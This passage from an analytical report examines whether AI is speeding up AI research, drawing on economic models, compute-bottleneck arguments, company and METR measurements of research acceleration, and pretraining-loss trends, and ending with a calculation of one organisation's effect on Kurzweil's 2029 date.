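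The economists roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about what sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent would produce. At that rate, a year's gain of seven points would slightly less than double research effort, which has to triple.

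These data are too weak to show which side of the threshold AI research is on. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the upper end of what technical workers reported in a METR survey, would work out to only about 4 per cent per point. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, which also depends on compute.

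Other errors could have the opposite effect. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A 2026 estimate covering every stage of development puts the gain at tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, and AI research has already passed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. No company publishes how its research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI systems, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

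The gain per point is also probably rising, so an average over sixteen points may understate the value of the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In its note, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

Tadepalli considers what would happen if recent trends continued. The compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07, just above the required threshold of 1.

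The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45. It comes from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software and the rest to compute. To estimate what share of research AI can do at a given horizon, Tadepalli assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and that research tasks vary in length in the same way as METR's 96 test tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do.

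Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges of published estimates, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. That figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much the estimates disagree. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

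The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much current AI adds to research, while Tadepalli estimates how much AI would add once it does nearly all the tasks. Together, they suggest that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but could become strong enough.

### Whether compute holds research back

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher, but each copy still has to test its ideas by training models, and the number of chips stays the same. The feedback loop continues if good judgement can make up for fewer experiments per copy, but otherwise the additional copies have to wait for chips.

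Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covered one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the price of renting chips and the amount of compute used for research. They then examined how the companies changed their mix of compute and people as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

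The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other in AI research. If it is above 1, one can largely replace the other. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without more of the other. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless compute grows with them.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on what they counted. Their estimate of *σ* was 2.58 with raw compute, which suggested that people and compute were good substitutes, but −0.10 when they counted experiments close in size to the largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

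The results differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of a calculation fell. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as each calculation became cheaper, which buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But an experiment near the size of the largest model became more expensive every year, and companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that nothing else could replace them.

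This difference determines whether the loop can sustain itself. If compute and labour are good substitutes, self-sustaining acceleration requires the direct effect of existing algorithms plus *λ* to exceed 1, and Whitfill and Wu consider this possible. If *σ* is below 1, additional AI researchers matter less and less, until only the direct effect remains. In the accelerating illustration above, the total would fall from 1.12 to 0.4. Self-sustaining acceleration would then require the direct effect alone to exceed 1, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

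Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that this could badly distort the second result, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

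Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had answered the compute objection a few months before this study. His Forethought paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with the case against his own view. Researchers at Epoch AI had taken a *σ* of about 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing. If compute and labour matter equally today, this implies that an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. The limit is twofold at a *σ* of 0.5, 32-fold at 0.83 and about a thousandfold at 0.91, and there is no limit at 1.

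Davidson thinks a limit below tenfold is implausible, because researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory can't save in these ways. He adds that the manufacturing studies cover cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed only about twofold, whereas AI might change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers but not of cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one.

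His strongest argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow together, so neither limits the other. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the requirement for acceleration becomes the same as when compute and labour are good substitutes, even if *σ* is below 1.

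This works only if researchers can learn enough from experiments of a fixed size. If every experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, more efficient algorithms don't help, because they raise the effective size of the experiment and the model equally. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving even though the world could run far fewer such experiments than a decade earlier. That is good evidence that large experiments aren't indispensable, but they may still matter. The companies were hiring very quickly in those years, which could have made up for having fewer experiments.

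Davidson concluded that limited compute would probably not slow a software explosion early on but might well do so later. He estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Even if limited compute permanently capped progress at, say, 30 times the present pace, researchers would do a year's work on algorithms in about twelve days.

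Davidson had also estimated the returns to software research, assuming that AI could already do all of it. According to Tadepalli's summary, Davidson and Daniel Eth estimated that each doubling of research effort produces between 1 and 4 doublings in efficiency, while Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A value above 1 supports an explosion if compute is no obstacle. But an estimate from computer chess is only 0.83, so the evidence that returns are high enough is also mixed.

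### People, data and money

Human labour could hold research back if AI does most of the work but still lacks the judgement to choose worthwhile questions. A shortage of data could also slow research. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms has come from better data, such as better-filtered training text. Developers can filter out bad text only once, but they can keep making new exercises for models to practise on, and AI systems may learn to design these. A study by Ho and colleagues suggests that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, in which case data would not run short.

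Better algorithms may also be of little use without larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, new algorithms would add nothing once training compute stopped growing. But the difference might exist because researchers have had more compute every year and so have looked for methods that make good use of it. If compute stopped growing, they or their AI systems might find methods that suit smaller models.

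In practice, compute is still growing, partly because of AI itself. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which make better models. Kurzweil's equations leave out this feedback, but Cunningham and colleagues include it in a larger version of their model, where it can push progress over the threshold even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. This feedback is slower than the software loop because companies have to raise money and build data centres. While it lasts, AI progress can speed up without being self-sustaining in the strict sense, which requires acceleration even with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of compute.

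### Narrow gains and broad capability

AI helps with some parts of AI research more than others. Suppose that training a model has two parts that each account for half of the cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that part to a tenth would reduce the total by 45 per cent, and even eliminating it would reduce the total by only half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI began to help with the other part.

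Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly and cheaply but reach only the lower branches. If the robots can reach 60 per cent of the apples, the other 40 per cent stay on the tree however many robots there are. People then continue at the same percentage rate as before. Each new generation of AI reaches higher and produces another jump, but the pace between jumps doesn't rise. Growth would become explosive only if each doubling of the time horizon produced more than one further doubling in the next generation.

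A public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible gave some support to this picture. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method that people invented, saved 21 per cent, whereas two improvements from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each. In a METR test on the same task, published in July 2026, agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding more, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents in these results date from early and mid-2026, and the leading models of late 2026 may find ideas that they missed.

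AI could also become excellent at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. Research on algorithms suits AI because a computer can check within minutes or hours whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities have to exceed the threshold for algorithms to keep accelerating, and they expect this narrow acceleration to come first, in areas such as programming and mathematics. It could spread if, for example, AI discovered how to learn new skills from far fewer examples.

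Kurzweil's Singularity depends on AI speeding up research in other fields as well as its own. A feedback loop in which AI improved only AI software might bring human-level AI sooner, but the merger of people and machines also requires faster progress in neuroscience and surgery.

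## Measurements of AI research speed since 2025

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and outsiders have begun to check some of them. It is easier to count the hours that AI agents run and the code they write than to find out whether the work succeeds and how much time it saves people. Only better models could bring the Singularity closer, and companies can also improve models by buying more chips or changing how they train them.

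### Agent hours, experiments and code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares how long agents run with how long people work. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. But 3.1 workdays are about 25 hours, so a researcher who leaves one agent running day and night nearly reaches that figure. The time an agent spends stuck on a bug also counts as much as the time it spends solving a problem.

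Spending on agents grew even faster. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) puts the November figure at $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Researchers would hardly use so much AI if it were useless, but these sums don't measure how much the research produced.

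The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher, among those who run any, also reached a record in August 2026. The number had risen along with use of Codex, the company's coding agent, since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also acquired much more compute over that period, and with twice as many chips, the same people could run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI.

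Some of the clearest changes at OpenAI were in routine support. Attendance fell at the office hours that teams held for researchers with failing experiments, and one team ended its office hours so it could work on other improvements. Agents did very little high-level planning.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because longer code isn't necessarily better. Human review of the extra code has become a bottleneck.

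### From eightfold code to a twofold gain

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research a person does when code output rises eightfold. He starts with a standard equation from economics:

Y = C^β × R^(1 − β)

Here *Y* is a researcher's total output, *C* is the amount of code, *R* is everything else the researcher does, such as thinking and writing, and *β* is the share of time spent coding before AI. If *C* rises eightfold and *R* stays the same, *Y* rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa assumes researchers used to spend half their time coding, so *Y* rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

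This equation fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, so Kwa also tried a more general version in which the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, can vary. The code output is eight times the old level in every row of the table.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
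| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The gain hardly changes because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If code is of little use without other work, they shift hours to that work, and output can rise eightfold only if AI makes coding enormously faster. If code can replace other work, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough for the same increase.

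The result is much more sensitive to *β*. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, the gain is 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa says he is very uncertain about this share.

AI may also write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 gives a 4.4-fold rise. With that correction and a coding share of one third, the gain falls to about 1.6. Researchers also ask for code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a program to diagram a project's tasks, and some may write more code because coding has become fun.

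Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation makes it hard to believe that AI coding agents barely help, but an estimate of a twofold gain depends on assumptions that only Anthropic has the data to check.

Making researchers more productive speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the pace of research rises with researcher productivity to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. If researchers become 2.8 times as productive and compute stays the same, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require them to be 3.5 times as productive. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall rate of progress.

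### Whether the agents succeed

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

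Researchers chose these tasks for agents, and their choices change over time. The success rate understates the improvement in agents if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn which jobs agents do well and stop handing over the rest. OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

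Anthropic reports a larger rise in the success rate on its most open-ended tasks, from 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. A Claude model also judged these sessions, and counted one as successful only if nobody had to correct the agent.

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which avoids the problem of changing tasks. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so the latest result doesn't mean that a real training run could be made 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

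Choosing what to try next is harder to test than carrying it out. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared their suggestions with the person's choice. The best model of November 2025 made the better choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are useful for catching mistakes, but these results don't support replacing a researcher who is on the right track.

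*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts over whole projects, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Opus 5.5 drew conclusions from the results. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, and efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

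If a shortage of chips limits research, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is like having 2.3 times as many chips. TasteVal is therefore better evidence on the compute bottleneck than any measure of how much code is written. But those taking the test did not choose its eight problems, and the recruited experts may know them less well than a company's researchers know their own models.

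Anthropic ran an experiment with similar limits, in which AI agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the question and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

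### How much time AI saves

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. On average, AI made them about 20 per cent slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to developers' inexperience with AI tools, which no longer applies at an AI company. The models of early 2025 were also much weaker than today's. The gap between the measured slowdown and what developers believed now matters more than the slowdown itself, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

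METR followed up with newer models and reported in February 2026 that these appeared to speed developers up materially, but the trial method had developed a problem. Kwa explains that developers had become too reluctant to work without AI. If they refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, a trial underestimates the gain.

METR tried two cheaper methods. In February 2026 it analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the time the seven staff members actually spent. This range is closer to an upper limit on the time saved than to an average, because people use an agent for the jobs that suit it, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

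The second method was a survey in which METR asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026, and they expected a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. The fourfold gain reported at Anthropic came from a similar poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The gain has very likely risen well above its early 2025 level, but nobody has measured it with a sound control group.

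### Whether models improve faster

If AI saves researchers time, models should start to improve faster. One place to check is the public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 quickly. In April 2026 METR classified the records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. AI systems' improvements had each saved only about 1 per cent of training time. The records include only ideas that worked, so they don't show whether two in three of the agents' ideas succeeded or two in a thousand. The contest also covers only one stage of training, and its model has 124 million adjustable connections, far fewer than the leading models.

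METR's *Notes* also include an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records have an advantage over a company's own figures because other people can check the results they count. But they measure AI research less directly, because only some new algorithms help to train better models, and the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking.

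Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI capability and checked how well they predicted the performance of later models. One of the curves reaches infinity at a definite date. On three of the measures, progress since 2023 had sped up. The best fit was two separate straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones.

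Other accelerating curves fitted individual measures almost as well, so the data could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that the other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

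This acceleration began in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. AI agents can't have caused much of it, because in METR's trial, the AI tools of early 2025 still slowed experienced developers down.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The best evidence for a later acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

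Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

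METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

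Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing the details could help other developers speed up. METR's researchers had seen this evidence and still considered much of it open to several interpretations.

Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during the year. Its public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed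 the company's early-warning threshold in July.

The graph has another possible interpretation besides a steady doubling. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that scores jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. On that interpretation, part of the apparent acceleration came from a one-time increase in model size, and only the steeper slope afterwards could reflect AI's help with research.

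Google DeepMind, however, reported in the same month that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

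Yet by the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true. Chip companies had to keep adding researchers just to keep their growth rate steady, and AI may likewise supply the extra effort that keeps progress from slowing. AI's help might also have grown after the October report. But the report deserves more weight on whether progress had sped up, because it measured the rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement about its causes.

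### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks become less useful once models answer almost every question correctly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe this growing problem in METR's own tests. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, shows no sign of reaching such a limit. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the piece that came next.

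A related measure, perplexity, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model has a perplexity of 4, its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released loss data for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that better prediction underlies most of the abilities of modern AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of loss, therefore fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and 14 per cent a year in the second.

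Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that training can still remove. If that fraction is a fifth, successive tenfold increases reduce the removable loss from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, so each reduction is smaller than the last. With compute growing at a steady rate, the line should flatten.

AI's help with research is one possible reason it steepened. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of human research took effect at once, and the company could use compute it had not been able to use well before. gw thinks any other explanation has to do better than this one.

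The earlier data support gw's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. The sevenfold figure is high partly because progress before the break was unusually slow. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. The sample of code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, which can change the average loss per piece.

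Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who released Anthropic's loss curve in December, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If tripling compute adds about seven points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, that 22-point gain would otherwise have required about 30 times as much compute.

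Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend, while the capability indexes of Epoch AI and METR have stayed on theirs. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long written reasoning. A model might predict each next piece of text much better without getting a similar benefit from thinking at length, and scores on the indexes depend on both.

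In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, Anthropic's index could accelerate while Epoch AI's stayed on trend. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because skill at long programming tasks matters more for AI research.

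### Three causes of the same curve

Rising compute, new training methods and help from AI can each produce the same acceleration. If compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, and each tripling adds seven points to the index, the index rises by 14 points a year. The table shows three ways it could rise by 28 points in a year instead.

| What changes | Growth in compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Index points gained |
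|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 times | 3 times | 14 |
| Companies add chips much faster | 27 times | 3 times | 28 |
| A new training method makes training nine times as efficient | 3 times | 27 times | 28 |
| AI makes research on algorithms three times as fast | 3 times | 27 times | 28 |

A graph of the index would look the same at first in the last three cases. If the cause was unusual purchases of chips or a new method, progress would return to 14 points a year once companies had finished the purchases or used up the method's benefits. If the cause was AI's help, progress could stay at 28 points a year or rise further, provided that the help grew faster than the research problems got harder.

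The causes overlap. Reasoning models came from a change in training method, but they also use more compute to answer each question. AI agents may find the next training method, and more compute lets people and agents test more ideas. Greenblatt's formula implies that tripling a company's research compute speeds up its research about 1.6-fold, even without any help from AI.

The arithmetic also gives a rough check on METR's findings at Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress doubled from 14 points a year to 28 while its training compute kept growing at the old rate, all of the extra 14 points would have come from better algorithms, which would have been improving three times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, research on algorithms ran about 2.1 times as fast as it would have without it. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain per researcher implies that research ran about 1.7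 times as fast in the spring, before Anthropic had its autumn models. The two figures are reasonably close, though both depend on guesses.

Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that if AI caused most of the speed-up, better models add more to research than he had expected. If it did not, the same research effort now produces more progress than before, unless hiring or the compute for experiments also grew faster. Either a larger contribution from AI or more progress from the same effort makes a self-sustaining acceleration more likely, but neither shows that AI research has passed the threshold of about 15 per cent more productivity per index point.

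Davidson thinks the evidence "could still go either way". Anthropic sped up even though its training compute grew no faster, which counts against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without more chips. But its compute was still growing every year, and a twofold speed-up can't show whether a shortage of chips would prevent progress at five or ten times the old pace.

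## How far one organisation can bring the date forward

Kurzweil joined Google thirteen years after he published his 2029 date, so his time there is a small test of whether one company's resources could change that date.

### Kurzweil at Google

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, recruited Kurzweil personally. In 2012 Kurzweil showed him a draft of *How to Create a Mind*, a book about how the brain recognises patterns, and said he wanted to start a company to build software on the same principles. Page persuaded him to build it at Google instead. Kurzweil had spent his career at companies he founded, but he said the resources he needed were "uniquely at Google", which had enormous amounts of text and the computers and specialists to use it.

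Some commentators thought Kurzweil might now help bring about the Singularity before the date he had predicted. One Slashdot reader expected him to steer some of Google's research towards it and persuade the company's engineers to take a broader view of technology. Another wrote that Kurzweil had not been on the cutting edge for decades. A third added "serving ads" to the end of a statement in which Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, welcomed Kurzweil and described the value of his approach to Google's projects.

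Kurzweil's team worked on getting computers to understand language, and much of what it learned went into email. Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to messages, began outside his team. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* recounts that a member of the Gmail team asked whether such a thing was possible. Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, describe a new version that used a hierarchical model of language and produced more usable suggestions with less computation. A year later, Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018), in *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris*, launched some word-association games and a tool that answered questions with passages from books.

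The Google research that most influenced later AI came from outside Kurzweil's team. In 2017 eight researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that compares all the words in a passage at once instead of reading them in order. This let developers train much larger language models on many chips in parallel. Kurzweil's team used the transformer in one version of its Universal Sentence Encoder, a program for comparing the meanings of sentences, and OpenAI used it in the first GPT model.

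After ten years at Google, Kurzweil said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had "stayed with 2029". When he drew his curve, he already assumed that well-equipped researchers would keep making progress, so he had no reason to change the date unless he expected Google to do better than the curve. The unchanged date therefore doesn't prove that his work there had no effect.

Kurzweil may have had more influence as a writer. *Time* magazine's profile *Ray Kurzweil* names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jan Leike, a leading researcher at Anthropic, among the people his books inspired to work on AI. Some of them would probably have entered the field without his books, though nobody can say how much later.

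### If a fifth of the effort disappeared

An organisation's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened with its work and what would have happened without it. Kurzweil did not estimate this, but his equations allow the rough calculation below, which is original to this report.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the growth rate of knowledge, *W*, is proportional to the resources, *N*, that people devote to computing:

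d(ln W)/dt = c₁c₂N

Each unit of effort therefore adds the same amount to ln *W*, whether it comes this year or in ten years. If human-level AI requires a particular level of knowledge, it also requires a fixed total amount of effort.

Suppose first that effort is constant and the milestone is *T* years away. If a share *s* of the effort disappears for good, the rest has to do the same total at a slower pace, and the wait becomes

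T/(1 − s)

With *T* = 20 and *s* = 0.2, this is 20/0.8 = 25 years. Losing a fifth of the effort costs five years.

Now suppose that effort grows exponentially at a rate *g*. The total effort up to year *T* is proportional to e^(gT) − 1. Without the missing share, the milestone arrives in a later year T′, when

(1 − s)(e^(gT′) − 1) = e^(gT) − 1

For a distant date, both exponentials are so large that subtracting 1 hardly matters. Leaving it out and taking logarithms gives

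T′ − T ≈ −ln(1 − s)/g

With *s* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.4, the delay is 0.223/0.4 = 0.56 years, or less than seven months. It is so short because effort grows by 49 per cent a year, so the remaining four fifths needs only 0.56 years to grow back to the original total. From then on, effort follows its original schedule with the same 0.56-year delay.

The table shows the wait after a fifth of the effort disappears. Kurzweil's fitted curve implies the slow growth rate of 1.2 per cent for resources. The fastest rate is Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of recent growth in AI research effort.

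| Growth in total effort | A 3-year wait becomes | A 20-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 years | 25 years |
| 1.2% a year | 3.7 years | 24.3 years |
| 49% a year | 3.4 years | 20.6 years |
| Tripling every year | 3.2 years | 20.2 years |

On this calculation, a small team makes almost no difference to the date. If Kurzweil's group had supplied a thousandth of the world's effort, with effort growing by 49 per cent a year, losing the group would have delayed a distant date by about a day. Losing half of all effort would delay it by 1.7 years, and losing nine tenths would delay it by 5.8 years.

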